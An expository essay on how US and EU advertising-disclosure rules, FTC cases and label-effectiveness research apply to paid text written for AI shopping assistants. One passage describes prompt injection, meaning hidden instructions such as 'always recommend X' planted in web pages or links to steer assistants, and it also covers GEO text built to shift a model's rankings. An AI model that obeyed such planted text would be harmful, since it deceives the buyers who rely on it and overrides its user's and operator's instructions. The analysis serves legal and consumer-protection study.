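# Disclosure norms for commercially motivated text written for machine readers

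## What machine readers are, and what advertising disclosure is for

Advertising disclosure means telling an audience that someone with a stake in a sale wrote or paid for a message. Newspapers print "Advertisement" above paid columns, broadcasters name their sponsors, and people who promote products on social media mark their paid posts. In the United States, the duty to disclose comes mainly from Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans deceptive commercial practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, enforces it. In the European Union, Article 26 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms to label every ad, name the party behind it and explain why a user was chosen to see it. Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) observe in *Ads for Agents* that both sets of rules assume a user who sees each ad next to its label.

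The first audience for some commercial text is now a machine reader, which is software that takes in text and acts on it or passes it on. Search crawlers, which copy web pages for search engines, have done this for decades. A newer kind of machine reader is the AI agent, a language model that searches, calls tools or buys on a user's behalf. People usually deal with such a model through an assistant, a product such as a chatbot or a shopping helper. The operator is the company that runs the assistant and decides what it shows. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) reports that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, many of them to compare products and decide what to buy.

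With so many buyers asking machines, sellers have good reason to write for them. Generative engine optimization (GEO) is the practice of writing or placing text so that AI assistants mention or recommend a product, and a number of firms sell it as a service. Whether disclosure rules cover such text is an open question, because the buyer may see only an answer that a model generated from it.

### How an assistant answers a shopping question

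Suppose a buyer tells an agent to find the best office chair under $400. The agent can read a review that ranks a $379 chair first, on a site that looks independent. The chair's maker paid the site to publish it. *Position* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case in which a user asks ChatGPT for the best office chair while a retailer has hired a GEO firm to get its chairs into the answer. The user wants neutral advice, the operator wants a good answer, the retailer wants sales, and the GEO firm works to get the retailer exposure.

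According to OpenAI's help page *Shopping with ChatGPT Search*, ChatGPT combines the buyer's query with context such as saved memories and standing instructions, and focuses more on price if the buyer states a budget. OpenAI's *Introducing shopping research in ChatGPT* (2025) describes a slower mode in which the assistant asks clarifying questions about budget and features, searches for a few minutes, and writes a buyer's guide with sources.

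The next step is retrieval, in which the assistant fetches outside text and gives it to the model that writes the answer. Wen and colleagues describe it as two passes over an index of pages that a search engine has already copied. The first pass uses a match that takes little computation, for instance on keywords, to narrow the index to a manageable set of candidates. The second ranks those candidates more precisely, typically by comparing numerical representations of the question and of each document. Only the top few go to the model, so the rest have no effect on the answer.

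Because of that hard cutoff, a small edit to a page can be enough to make its product appear in the answer. The wording of the question can also change which sites are cited. In a small test with 30 pairs of questions and seven OpenAI and Gemini models, Wen and colleagues reworded each question without changing its meaning and compared the websites that the answers cited. With the Gemini models, every rewording changed the set of cited sites.

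Machine readers can't reach every page. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026), which measured what websites serve to different visitors, found that about one in five sites refuses an agent that identifies itself as AI. Merchants can also send OpenAI a direct feed of their product listings, and the shop platform Shopify already passes its merchants' data to ChatGPT.

The model then writes its answer, drawing on the retrieved text and, as OpenAI notes, on what it would have answered before any search. ChatGPT may shorten product titles, attach labels such as "Budget-friendly", and summarise reviews from public websites. OpenAI does not verify those reviews. The paid chair review can therefore appear in the answer as half a sentence about lumbar support, in the assistant's own wording, possibly with a link that the buyer will not open.

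Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, put this process into a formula. Leaving out a term they include for advertisers' bids, it reads:

P(x | u, q) = Σ_D P(x | u, D, q) · P(D | q)

Here x is a product, u the user's preferences, q the question and D a set of retrieved documents. The chance that the assistant recommends the chair is the sum, over all possible sets of documents, of the chance of retrieving that set times the chance that the model picks the chair given that set. Money can affect either factor. A GEO firm that cannot bid for a place can still change the documents. What Wen and colleagues call "retrieval booster" text raises the first factor by resembling the questions that buyers ask. Their "ranking shifter" text raises the second by changing how the model ranks the product once the page has been retrieved.

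Some agents also make the purchase. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November 2026 for Pro subscribers in the United States. Steele (2026) reported in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that the user reviews the items, sees the total, picks a card and approves the purchase with a security check such as a fingerprint. Those checks cover what the agent is buying and how much it costs, but not the evidence that led the agent to this chair. OpenAI says it aims to gradually give agents more control.

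### Four kinds of commercial text

An agent looking for a chair may find the maker's own product page. Readers can tell whose page it is without a label, and much of the optimisation of such pages is harmless. Wen and colleagues classify it as benign when the seller makes true facts clearer and easier to retrieve, and as malicious when the seller adds invented statistics or fake endorsements. But even an honest product page raises a small disclosure problem. On the maker's site, "relieves back pain" is visibly a seller's claim. When an assistant repeats it without attribution, the buyer no longer sees the web address and logo that showed who was making the claim.

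The paid review is a different case because it appears under someone else's name. It is native advertising if it is made to look like the unpaid articles around it. The FTC's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023), which give the agency's interpretation of how Section 5 applies to endorsements, define an endorsement as any promotional message that consumers are likely to take for the views of someone other than the advertiser. The chair review fits that definition if people read it. The payment is a material connection, the term for any tie between endorser and seller, such as a payment or gift, that could change how much weight a reader gives the endorsement. GEO firms are particularly interested in third-party sites because assistants often retrieve and cite reviews and forums.

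An agent may also meet an instruction addressed to the model, such as "always recommend X", an example from Wen and colleagues. They also cite a Microsoft report of hidden prompts in "Summarize with AI" links, which steered assistants towards particular companies. Such text works, if it works at all, because the model treats a passage from a web page as an order from the user or the operator. It makes no claim about the chair. A label would be a poor remedy, since an author who hides an instruction does not want to disclose it, and a buyer would still object to one that was honestly labelled. Such instructions appears to be uncommon on the open web, since *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* found that content written only for agents is rare.

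Finally, some advertisements arrive in a tool's results. Agents call outside services through standards such as the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and the service returns text, which the agent's software adds to the model's input. A shopping tool might list ten chairs and put one first because its seller paid, with "Sponsored" in brackets beside it. Pouryousef and colleagues stress that this label is only text in the model's input. What the model writes next determines whether the user sees the ad and whether the label appears with it.

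All four differ from ads that an operator sells and shows to its own users. OpenAI began testing such ads in the United States on 9 February 2026, for people on its Free and Go plans. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, they appear below the response with a clear label and run on systems separate from the chat model. ChatGPT cannot see them by default, so a user who wants to discuss an ad has to share it with the assistant first. By contrast, the model sees the paid chair review and the user does not.

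Other operators keep a similar boundary. In a survey of official documents as of May 2026, Qiu and Mei found that Microsoft places ads below its Copilot assistant's answers, and that Google shows them above, below and in some markets within AI Overviews, the generated summaries on its search pages. Perplexity told users that advertisers could not pay to appear among its related products, and Anthropic promised to keep its assistant Claude free of ads. Qiu and Mei knew of no production system with a publicly documented auction for places inside the generated text. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a test of "Sponsored Agents", which OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes as business-sponsored agents that a person can talk to after clicking an ad.

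OpenAI assures users that advertisers cannot shape or rank ChatGPT's responses, and it calls its shopping research results "organic". Both statements concern only what OpenAI sells. The chair maker paid a review site, not OpenAI, and the review can reach the model as ordinary web content without anyone at OpenAI breaking a promise or knowing about the payment.

### What disclosure is for

The best-established purpose of advertising disclosure in American law is to keep people from mistaking a seller's message for someone else's. The FTC's *Enforcement Policy Statement on Deceptively Formatted Advertisements* treats an ad as deceptive when it misleads reasonable consumers about its nature or source in a way likely to affect their choices, even if every claim about the product is true. The $379 chair might be excellent and the review accurate in every detail, but the review is still deceptive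 because it presents the maker's message as a stranger's opinion.

A model is not a consumer, so when a model is the first reader, one has to consider what the buyer believes. The buyer never sees the review, only an assistant's answer such as "reviewers rank this chair first", and assumes that answer rests on independent opinion. The buyer therefore still holds a false belief, but about the assistant's answer rather than the review.

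The FTC's own texts support both sides on whether that is enough. Its Guides define a "clear and conspicuous" disclosure as one that ordinary consumers will easily notice and understand. In one of their examples, an ad's disclosure is plain on a computer but not on a smartphone, and the FTC counts it as inadequate because some consumers will see the ad on a phone. One could argue by analogy that a seller who knows that many buyers will meet a review through an assistant must make sure the disclosure survives there too. The analogy is weak in one respect, because an advertiser can test how its ad looks on a phone and fix it, while nobody outside the operator controls how an assistant paraphrases a page. The FTC also judges a targeted ad by its effect on ordinary members of the group it targets. Text that targets only models has no such group if the principle is read literally, but the principle's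 purpose suggests judging the text by its effect on the buyers those models serve. That seems the better reading, since a seller gains nothing from persuading software unless a person ends up paying.

Disclosure also lets readers decide how much to discount an endorsement. *Disclosure of material connections* (2025), in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires disclosure when a connection might affect the "weight or credibility" of an endorsement and the audience would not expect it. A person who sees "Paid review" at the top of a page can be more skeptical of the praise and take more notice of any faults the review admits.

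When an agent does the reading, the model can give the paid review less weight, or the assistant can mention the payment and let the buyer judge. Neither happens automatically, and Qiu and Mei point out that users cannot discount what they cannot perceive. They also identify a problem that remains even after an honest notice. They define commercial influence as the difference between the probability of recommending the product with the commercial intervention and the probability without it. A buyer who learns that one of six sources took money still has only a single blended recommendation, and cannot work out what it would have been without the payment. The operator could test this by running the question again without the paid review and checking whether the assistant still recommends the chair.

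The FTC does not generally think that paid product placement in entertainment needs a label when it makes no objective claim, such as when a brand of chair appears in the background of a film, because viewers then have no claim to give extra credence to. This exception may not fit machine readers, because mentions that make no such claim may still be material to them. Wen and colleagues describe a GEO method that spreads many posts about a product across sites that assistants often cite. With this method, the number of mentions can help the product even if no single post would persuade anybody.

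A third reason for disclosure is that people are entitled to ignore advertising. According to the FTC (2015), knowing that something is an ad affects people's decisions about "whether they want to open it, click it, or read it at all". The agency's older cases concern what it calls misleading door openers. In 1976 it ordered an encyclopedia company's sales staff, some of whom had posed as survey-takers, to present a card stating the purpose of the visit before entering a home. Congress applied the same thinking to commercial email in the CAN-SPAM Act, which bans false sender and subject lines. The act's findings list the time recipients spend opening and discarding such messages as a cost.

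An agent spares the buyer most of the time spent reading reviews, since it can read one more in moments. But the right to refuse advertising keeps some value. A buyer might tell the agent to leave out reviews that sellers paid for, and the agent can comply only if it can identify them. The timing of the disclosure also matters. The FTC holds that a notice shown after the click does not cure a misleading headline. For a language model, the closest equivalent to the click is the moment when text enters its input, since a hidden instruction can take effect from then on. A label that software can check during retrieval, before the model has the page, therefore protects the right to refuse better than a sentence at the foot of the article.

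Legal scholars have been more concerned with the damage covert advertising does beyond the individual reader. Goodman's *Stealth Marketing and Editorial Integrity* covers marketers who use editors to pass off promotion as editorial content, a practice that a US sponsorship law has restricted in broadcasting for nearly a century. *Regulating “Stealth” Marketing*, a post on the law professor Eric Goldman's blog, summarises her argument that shill content makes people less able to trust content in general, and that sponsorship rules should therefore extend to the internet. On this account, the paid chair review harms even readers who never buy a chair, because it gives them a reason to doubt honest reviews.

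Hidden advertising also hurts honest sellers. Wen and colleagues describe a process of adverse selection, in which hidden information drives the better participants out of a market. If firms that hide promotion inside neutral-looking pages get more recommendations than firms that buy labelled ads, other firms will learn to hide theirs. This is a prediction from economic theory, not a measurement, but sellers do have more to lose when buyers use an assistant. A rival chair that drops from second to fifth in a list of search results is still on the page, but if it drops out of the retrieved set, or the agent calls a shopping tool that does not stock it, the buyer never learns that it exists.

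The same concern for competition is also a reason to object to labelling. If assistants mark down whatever carries a label and let unlabelled promotion through, honest sellers may lose out to those who don't disclose. Wen and colleagues discuss a related worry that labels will be applied to legitimate pages and lower trust in them for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. They propose labelling only on signals that leave little doubt, such as sponsorship markup in a page's code. This limits false alarms but misses the chair maker who leaves no such signal.

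A disclosure label that names the payer also leaves a record that regulators, rivals and journalists can check. If a seller demonstrably paid for a review, the lack of a label is itself evidence. Under its Guides, the FTC expects advertisers to monitor whether their endorsers disclose, which is far easier when everyone can see the disclosures.

Machine readers make advertising harder to monitor in some ways and easier in others. Assistants answer in private conversations, and their answers change with the wording of the question, so an investigator cannot collect them like newspapers. Wen and colleagues propose sending a fixed set of questions to several assistants on a schedule, such as daily for two weeks, and estimate the cost at roughly $50 to $300. Such an audit can show that assistants keep recommending the same chair, but not who paid. Machine-readable labels would help identify the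 payer, because a crawler could collect millions of them. For tool results, Pouryousef and colleagues suggest comparing what a tool's provider declares about its ads with the tracking codes in its links, which often show who earns a commission.

### Four steps from the label to the user

Disclosure on a printed page depends only on whether the reader notices the label, but when an agent comes between the page and the reader, the disclosure has to get through four steps.

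1. *The text carries a label.* A label is a notice, visible to people or coded for machines, that text was paid for or comes from an interested party. The review site might print "Paid for by the manufacturer" above the article, or add the sponsorship tag that web links can carry.
2. *The label reaches the model.* Retrieval software often discards a page's code and cuts the rest into passages. The paragraph that praises the chair may get through while the notice at the top of the page, or the tag inside the link, stays behind.
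3. *The model recognises the label.* It has to connect a phrase such as "in partnership with" to payment, and to this review rather than to a banner beside it.
4. *The assistant tells the user.* This is relay: the assistant passes on to its user the commercial tie behind a text it relied on, in words the buyer will notice and close to the recommendation they qualify.

The losses compound from step to step. Let p₁ be the share of paid texts that carry a label, and let p₂, p₃ and p₄ be the share that each later step passes on, of the labels that reach it. The user then hears about p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ of the paid texts behind the answers. If each share were 80 per cent, an invented figure, the product would be about 41 per cent, so most commercial ties would go unmentioned even though each step was fairly reliable.

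Parts of the chain can be bypassed. A model might recognise an unlabelled paid review from its wording or links, which would make up for the missing label. An operator might also show the label without relying on the model. Pouryousef and colleagues propose that tools attach a structured note to each ad, with the advertiser's name and the reason the ad was selected, so that the user interface can display the note beside the item whatever the model writes.

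How far a label must travel depends on its purpose. If it is a record for enforcers, it only has to exist. If it is meant to make a model give the review less weight, it must also reach the model and the model must recognise it, but nobody has to tell the buyer. Correcting the buyer's false belief about who recommended the chair takes all four steps, and the last one, telling the buyer, has to happen when the buyer is looking, such as at the approval screen in ChatGPT Wallet. If an agent could buy any chair under $400 without asking, the buyer would learn that the review was paid for only after the chair had arrived, if at all.

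## How the Federal Trade Commission has policed disguised advertising

The FTC polices most disguised advertising under Section 5's general ban on deceptive practices, because it has no special statute to enforce. Over almost sixty years, it has applied that ban to restaurant columns, staged talk shows, paid video reviews and loan rankings that lenders could buy. It would judge a paid chair review on an independent-looking site under the same ban.

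### The deception test

Under the FTC's *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983), a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is material and likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances.

A representation can be stated outright or implied by an ad's layout, pictures or setting. Omissions are harder to judge, because every ad leaves things out. The FTC counts an omission as deceptive only when consumers need the missing fact to avoid a false belief, not merely when the fact would have been useful. The chair maker can therefore leave its marketing budget off its own website, but on a review site that looks independent, leaving out the payment misleads readers about who is speaking.

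"Likely to mislead" means the FTC does not have to prove that an ad fooled anyone. It considers the impression left by the whole ad and can often identify implied claims from the ad itself, without a survey. Accurate text may not make up for a false headline, since people may read only the headline.

The FTC judges an ad by how consumers acting reasonably would understand it, which protects sellers from far-fetched readings. Its example, in a 1963 decision, was that a few people might believe all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. But a reading can be reasonable even if most people don't share it, and an ad can be deceptive if it misleads only a significant minority of reasonable consumers. If an ad conveys two meanings to reasonable people and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one.

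A false impression is material if it is likely to affect what consumers choose or do. The FTC presumes that express claims and implied claims the seller meant to make are material. It also presumes that an omission is material if the seller knew, or should have known, that ordinary consumers needed the fact to evaluate the product. In other cases it may need evidence, such as a consumer survey.

The FTC also examines a practice more closely before bringing a case when the product is inexpensive, often bought and easy for buyers to judge, because sellers who deceive those buyers lose repeat customers. That deterrent would be weaker if an agent reordered the product and nobody reconsidered the choice.

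Two commissioners dissented from the 1983 statement, but its test has lasted. Mufarrige (2026), speaking as director of the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, restated it in much the same terms in *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium*.

### From restaurant columns to the 2015 statement

The FTC first dealt with ads in the form of news in a 1967 press release and a 1968 advisory opinion, both about a newspaper column that advertised local restaurants. According to the FTC, each write-up covered how the kitchen prepared a meal, the name of the chef or head waiter, the prices and whether guests could dance. The column looked like a feature article by an impartial writer, and the FTC thought it still did even with the prices printed. It suggested putting the word "ADVERTISEMENT" in clear type close to the column. It also warned that some ads might copy a news article so exactly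 that the caption would be "meaningless" and could not cure the deception.

Since then the FTC has kept asking for labels while doubting that they always work. In the 1980s, broadcasting regulators dropped their ban on programme-length commercials, and infomercials began to appear on television. The FTC brought its first infomercial case in 1989, against "Consumer Challenge", a programme with a host and supposed investigative reporters who asked whether a brand of sunglasses was an innovation or a "consumer rip-off". In nearly every later infomercial case, the FTC's order required the words "PAID ADVERTISEMENT" at the start and again whenever the programme gave ordering instructions. Repeating the notice reaches viewers who tuned in late and puts it on screen when viewers are deciding whether to buy.

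A 1996 FTC case involved a bookseller that mailed an ad disguised as a book review torn from a magazine. The ad was printed on glossy paper with a ripped left edge, and it had the heading "REVIEW", a byline, page numbers and part of an unrelated article on the back. A sticky note addressed the recipient by first name and read, "Try this. It works! J." A language model that received only the text would miss the glossy paper and the torn edge, but it would still have the byline and the heading.

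Later cases involved online advertising. In 2010 the FTC acted against a public relations firm whose employees had posed as ordinary customers to review a client's games in Apple's app store. In 2011 it sued marketers who ran fake news sites on which a supposed journalist claimed to have tested weight-loss pills. The FTC alleged that the sites were deceptive, including some that carried the word "Advertorial" in small print along the top border. In a 2003 securities case, a federal court had already found that "advertorial" did not tell readers that the companies featured in the articles had paid for them.

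The FTC brought these principles together in its December 2015 statement on deceptively formatted advertisements, when many publishers were selling ads that matched the style of their own pages. To decide whether an ad's format misleads, the FTC considers the ad's overall appearance, how closely it resembles the content around it, and what people expect from that kind of site. Some ads need no label, such as a picture of a sports car with the headline "Come and Drive X today", which is plainly an ad even in a news feed. When an ad needs a label, the wording must be simple and unequivocal, and the FTC judges it by whether reasonable consumers recognise the ad as advertising.

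In the statement, the FTC presumes that a false impression is material if it leads people to mistake an ad for a news article, an independent product review, an investigative report or scientific research. For the paid chair review, the FTC would therefore not need a survey to show that chair buyers care about the payment. The dispute would be over whether buyers thought the review was independent.

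### The influencer cases

The FTC brought its case against Machinima, a California online entertainment network, three months before the statement. According to the FTC, Machinima guaranteed at least 19 million views of videos by YouTube influencers to Starcom MediaVest Group, the agency managing Microsoft's advertising campaign for the Xbox One games console. Machinima paid $15,000 to one person with early access to the console, whose videos drew 250,000 views ($60 per thousand), and $30,000 to another, whose videos drew 730,000 (about $41 per thousand). It offered a larger group $1 per thousand views, up to a total of $25,000. It did not require any of them to disclose the payments.

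The FTC's order bans Machinima from presenting paid influencers as independent users and from paying any influencer who has not made the required disclosures. Machinima must also check within 90 days of a campaign's start that the disclosures are still in place. It paid no fine. GamesIndustry.biz's *FTC slaps Machinima for deceptive Xbox One ad campaign* reported an FTC representative's explanation that the agency had no authority to seek a fine for a breach of the FTC Act. However, Machinima could face a fine of up to $16,000 for each violation of the settlement.

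FTC staff also considered Microsoft and Starcom responsible for the missing disclosures. But the staff closed the investigation into both companies because the lapses seemed isolated, both had policies meant to prevent them, and both quickly made Machinima fix the problem once they learned of it.

In March 2016 the FTC reached its first native advertising settlement since the policy statement, with the department store chain Lord & Taylor, according to National Law Review's *FTC Settles With Lord & Taylor Over Native Advertisement and “Influencer” Promotion* (2016). Lord & Taylor had paid the online fashion magazine Nylon to run an article about its new clothing collection. The retailer edited the article, and it reviewed and approved the caption of a photo of a paisley dress on Nylon's Instagram account. Neither the article nor the post gave readers any sign that it was an ad.

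The FTC found that 50 fashion influencers posted photos of themselves in the dress over the same weekend. Lord & Taylor had given each of them the dress and paid them between $1,000 and $4,000. Their contracts required them to tag the store's account and include the hashtag "#DesignLab", and Lord & Taylor approved every post in advance. It did not ask for a disclosure, and none of the posts had one. The posts reached 11.4 million Instagram users in two days, and the dress sold out.

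The case is so clear because Lord & Taylor controlled the campaign. It insisted on a hashtag and could also have insisted on the word "ad". The company did not have to pay anything under the settlement, which forbids it to present paid advertising as independent and requires it to disclose unexpected ties to endorsers and to monitor its campaigns.

In the Warner Bros. case four months later, most of the videos did carry some disclosure, but in a place where few viewers would find it. Warner Bros. had hired Plaid Social to promote the video game *Shadow of Mordor* through YouTube influencers. IPWatchdog's *Warner Bros. settles FTC charges over deceptive YouTube influencer campaign marketing* (2016) reports nearly 30 sponsored videos with more than 5.5 million views in total, 3.7 million of them for a single video by the gamer PewDiePie.

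The influencers received free access to the game and, according to the FTC, payments ranging from hundreds to tens of thousands of dollars. Their contracts required "positive sentiment" and forbade them to show bugs or criticise the game. Warner Bros. told them to disclose the sponsorship in the description box below the video, but to put information about the game at the top of that box. Viewers therefore had to click "Show More" to find the disclosure, and one gamer wrote there that "No one reads this far into the description".

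The label then disappeared when influencers shared the videos on other sites. Warner Bros. required each influencer to promote the video on Facebook or Twitter, where posts of the videos had no "Show More" button. FTC staff had already advised advertisers not to use a platform for ads that need a disclosure if it has no room for a clear one. If that advice were applied strictly to AI assistants, whose paraphrases sellers cannot control, sellers would have to take the drastic step of asking AI crawlers to stay away from paid articles.

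Warner Bros. also settled without paying. The order requires it to disclose its ties to influencers, educate and monitor them and, in certain circumstances, withhold payment from those who don't comply or stop working with them.

### LendEDU and the sale of rankings

The LendEDU case, which the FTC announced in February 2020, is closer to the problem of shopping agents because it concerned a ranked list. LendEDU ran a website that compared student loans, credit cards and other financial products. It told visitors that its information was "objective", "accurate" and "unbiased", and that advertisers' money did not affect it. According to the FTC, LendEDU sold companies higher ratings and positions in its rankings.

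The FTC also alleged that LendEDU's employees or their relatives, friends and associates had written or made up 90 per cent of the 126 reviews of LendEDU on the review platform Trustpilot. All the reviews in that 90 per cent gave the site five stars.

LendEDU had to pay $350,000. MLex's *Push for tough penalties by Chopra, Slaughter pays off in LendEDU case* (2020) reported that experienced practitioners were surprised that the FTC had obtained any money. The FTC's final order forbids LendEDU from misrepresenting the objectivity of its rankings, the influence of payments on its content, or its ties to the companies it covers.

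In these four cases, the FTC charged whoever had organised the deception: a network of video makers in one, the advertiser in two, and the publisher of the rankings in the last. It charged none of the influencers. Each company had bought or placed the endorsements or sold positions in the rankings, so the FTC could cite contracts and payments. An assistant that summarises LendEDU's list would have no such contract, and its user would not see the page's promise of objectivity or any notice on it.

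### The 2023 Endorsement Guides

The Endorsement Guides, which the FTC revised in 2023, apply lessons from cases like these to many hypothetical examples. The Guides are advisory, so departing from them is not itself illegal, and the FTC would still have to prove deception under Section 5.

In one FTC example, which closely resembles the LendEDU case, a review site ranks wireless headphones and accepts money from manufacturers in exchange for higher positions. The FTC considers this deceptive whether or not the site claims to be objective, and it would hold the site, and possibly the manufacturer, liable. Disclosing the payments would not help, because they determine the order of the list. If the site only earned commissions on sales and did not let them affect the ranking, a clear notice would be enough. The FTC also considers reviews deceptive, even with a disclosure, when a manufacturer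 pays customers $20 each on the condition that their reviews are positive.

These examples show the limits of having an assistant tell its user who paid. The assistant could accurately say, "This site receives money from headphone makers," but that disclosure would not make a bought ranking useful advice.

The Guides also cover how much a disclosure must reveal. Some commenters wanted influencers to state the amount they received, but the FTC was not convinced that omitting it generally misleads consumers. The disclosure must still describe the kind of payment accurately. If a developer gives a reviewer a 99-cent game and $50, saying only that the game was free would be inadequate, because readers would assume the reviewer received nothing else. A model that shortens "free product and a fee" to "free product" would mislead readers in the same way.

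The Guides now define an endorser as someone or something that could "be or appear to be" an individual, group or institution. The FTC chose this wording to include virtual influencers, writers of fake reviews and organisations that do not exist, so an endorser does not have to be human or real.

For the FTC, whether a message is an endorsement depends on what consumers are likely to believe about its source, and a material connection needs disclosure when a significant minority of the audience does not understand or expect it. The FTC's definition of "clear and conspicuous" is written for people who see or hear the disclosure. A visual disclosure should stand out through its size, contrast, location and time on the screen, and a spoken one needs a suitable volume, speed and cadence. Most of these properties disappear when a page becomes plain text in a model's input.

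The definition also requires online disclosures to be "unavoidable". The FTC rejects a notice that appears only on an influencer's profile page, and one that is hidden until people click "more" when the endorsement itself is visible without the click. It also rejects small white text that appears on a light background and vanishes after five seconds. An agent that fetches the full text of a page could easily read all three notices. But if the agent leaves them out of its answer, its user is worse off than a person who visited the page and had the chance to click.

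Another example supports extending the rules to text written for machines. The FTC requires a disclosure to be in the same language as the ad, so a company that targets foreign-language speakers who cannot understand English may not print the disclosure in English. By analogy, a seller who writes for machines should use a label that machines can process. However, the foreign-language readers are themselves the consumers, so the analogy doesn't show that the rules can apply without a human audience.

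The Guides' provisions on liability cover not only advertisers and endorsers but also advertising agencies, public relations firms, review brokers, reputation management companies and "other similar intermediaries". One commenter objected that the word "intermediaries" alone could cover businesses with no part in the misconduct, so the FTC listed the types it had in mind. A GEO firm that commissions paid reviews for a client closely resembles a review broker, but the operator of an assistant that merely retrieves those reviews fits the list less clearly.

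### The 2024 rule and recent enforcement

In August 2024 the FTC adopted a binding rule on reviews and testimonials, which took effect that October. It bans fake reviews, including AI-generated reviews of experiences nobody had. It also bans paying for customer reviews on the condition that they be positive or negative, certain undisclosed reviews by company insiders, and websites that a company controls but presents as independent reviewers of its own products. The rule also prohibits some ways of suppressing bad reviews and the buying or selling of fake followers for commercial purposes.

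The main advantage of a rule over the Guides is that the FTC can seek civil penalties for knowing violations, even if the company has never broken an earlier order. The maximum was $51,744 per violation when the FTC adopted the rule. Under such a rule, a company in Machinima's position would risk civil penalties as well as having to promise better conduct. A rule had also become more valuable in 2021, when the Supreme Court held in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that one of the main legal provisions the agency had used to obtain money through the courts did not authorize it to do so.

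The rule would prohibit the chair maker from inventing customers, paying buyers for five-star reviews or secretly running its own "independent" chair site. It probably would not prohibit the maker from paying an outside site to rank its chair first, if the reviewer was real and had tried the chair, because such an article is not a customer review and the maker does not control the site. The rule therefore largely leaves out the type of text that GEO firms most want to place. For that text, the FTC would generally have to rely on Section 5, using the Guides to interpret it.

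The rule's definitions also differ in how much they depend on a human reader, as the table shows alongside the older ones.

| Term | Where the FTC defines it | What the definition depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 1983 statement | Whether a reasonable consumer is likely to form a false belief |
| Materiality | 1983 statement | Whether a consumer would probably choose or act differently |
| Endorsement | 2023 Guides | Whose opinion consumers are likely to think it is |
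| Clear and conspicuous | 2023 Guides | Whether ordinary consumers easily notice and understand the notice |
| Material connection that needs disclosure | 2023 Guides | Whether a significant minority of the audience does not expect it |
| Consumer testimonial | 2024 rule | Whether consumers are likely to think it reflects a customer's experience |
| Consumer review | 2024 rule | Who wrote it, or appears to have written it, and where it appears |

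Only the last definition does not depend on what a reader believes. A consumer review is an evaluation that a real or purported customer submits to a site that displays such evaluations. A fake review meets that definition even if only software ever reads it. The ban on fake reviews is therefore the easiest of these provisions to apply to text that sellers plant for machines, although the FTC would still have to show that the review's false claim was material.

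The FTC has used the rule cautiously so far. In December 2025 it sent letters warning ten companies about possible violations. The three subjects Mufarrige chose for an audience of advertising lawyers in March 2026 were price transparency, privacy and AI, not disguised advertising. The recent cases he described were mostly about hidden fees and subscriptions, such as a $60 million settlement with the grocery delivery company Instacart.

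Mufarrige defended the FTC's decision to set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, whose AI writing service could generate reviews. The earlier commission had alleged that Rytr gave others the means to deceive consumers. Mufarrige argued that the mere possibility of misuse was not enough to justify the order. He said the complaint did not allege that the product was inherently deceptive, or that Rytr knew or had reason to know that any particular customer would use it to break the law.

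This position would protect a company that sells general writing software, even if some of its customers use it to produce disguised advertising. It gives much less protection to a firm hired by a chair maker to place unlabelled reviews, because that firm knows about the payment and spreads the reviews itself. The FTC has continued to act against false claims about AI products. It alleged that Workado advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98.3 per cent accurate, although in the company's own tests it had been right only 53.2 per cent of the time on non-academic writing.

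### Whether labels work on people

The FTC's approach relies on people noticing and understanding labels, but experiments suggest that most readers of native advertising do not. In *Going Native*, Wojdynski and Evans (2016) showed 242 adults an ad presented as an online news article, and varied the wording and position of its label. Fewer than one in ten recognised it as advertising. Readers were more likely to recognise the ad when the label said "advertising" or "sponsored" than when it used a vaguer term such as "brand voice".

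Labels in the middle or at the bottom of the article also worked better than labels at the top. In a second experiment, Wojdynski and Evans tracked readers' eyes. About 90 per cent noticed the label when it was in the middle of the article, compared with 60 per cent at the bottom and 40 per cent at the top. Publishers often put the label at the top, where readers tend to skip it on their way to the story, but a model that receives the whole page does not skip it in this way.

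The low recognition rate does not seem unique to that sample. In *Reducing Native Advertising Deception*, Amazeen and Wojdynski (2019) showed a sponsored news article to a nationally representative sample of 738 American adults, and again fewer than one in ten recognised it as advertising. Younger readers, more educated readers and those who read the news mainly for information were more likely to recognise it.

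The FTC's staff ran a study in 2014 and 2015, published in 2017 as *Blurred Lines*. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, researchers observed and interviewed 48 people and tracked their eye movements as they used eight sets of web pages, four from search engines and four with native ads. Half of the pages were for desktop computers and half for phones. National Law Review's *Reading Between Blurred Lines* explains that the staff then improved the disclosures on those pages, for example by replacing "Sponsored" with "Ad" or changing the colours, fonts or background shading. People were more likely to recognise the ads as ads on the improved pages.

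The staff called the research exploratory, and its sample was small. Even if all 48 people had viewed the same page and half had recognised the ad, the 95 per cent margin of error would be about 14 percentage points either way. The study supports the modest conclusion that clearer labels help, but it cannot provide a reliable recognition rate for native advertising in general.

People can read a notice and still believe what it is meant to correct. The FTC tested ads whose testimonials carried the prominent warning "Results not typical", and others with a longer warning that readers were "not likely to have similar results". Neither warning adequately reduced the impression that the results were representative. The FTC now wants advertisers to state what buyers can generally expect, such as an average saving of $35 a month. This replaces the false belief with a specific fact, which a "sponsored"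 label alone does not do.

Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues (2020) pooled the results of 61 papers in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content*. On average, disclosure made people more likely to recognise advertising, think about its persuasive purpose and resist it. It also lowered their opinion of the brand and made the message less credible to them. These effects are roughly what the FTC intends, though advertisers may see them as labels backfiring. The averages cover many formats and kinds of label, so they do not predict how well a particular notice will work.

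Disclosure can backfire more seriously by leaving the reader worse off. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), people estimated the value of coins in jars with help from advisers who had a better view. Some advisers were paid more when the estimate was accurate, and others when it was high. Those paid for high estimates suggested about $20 on average when they kept their incentive secret, and about $24 when they had to disclose it. Those paid for accuracy suggested about $16.

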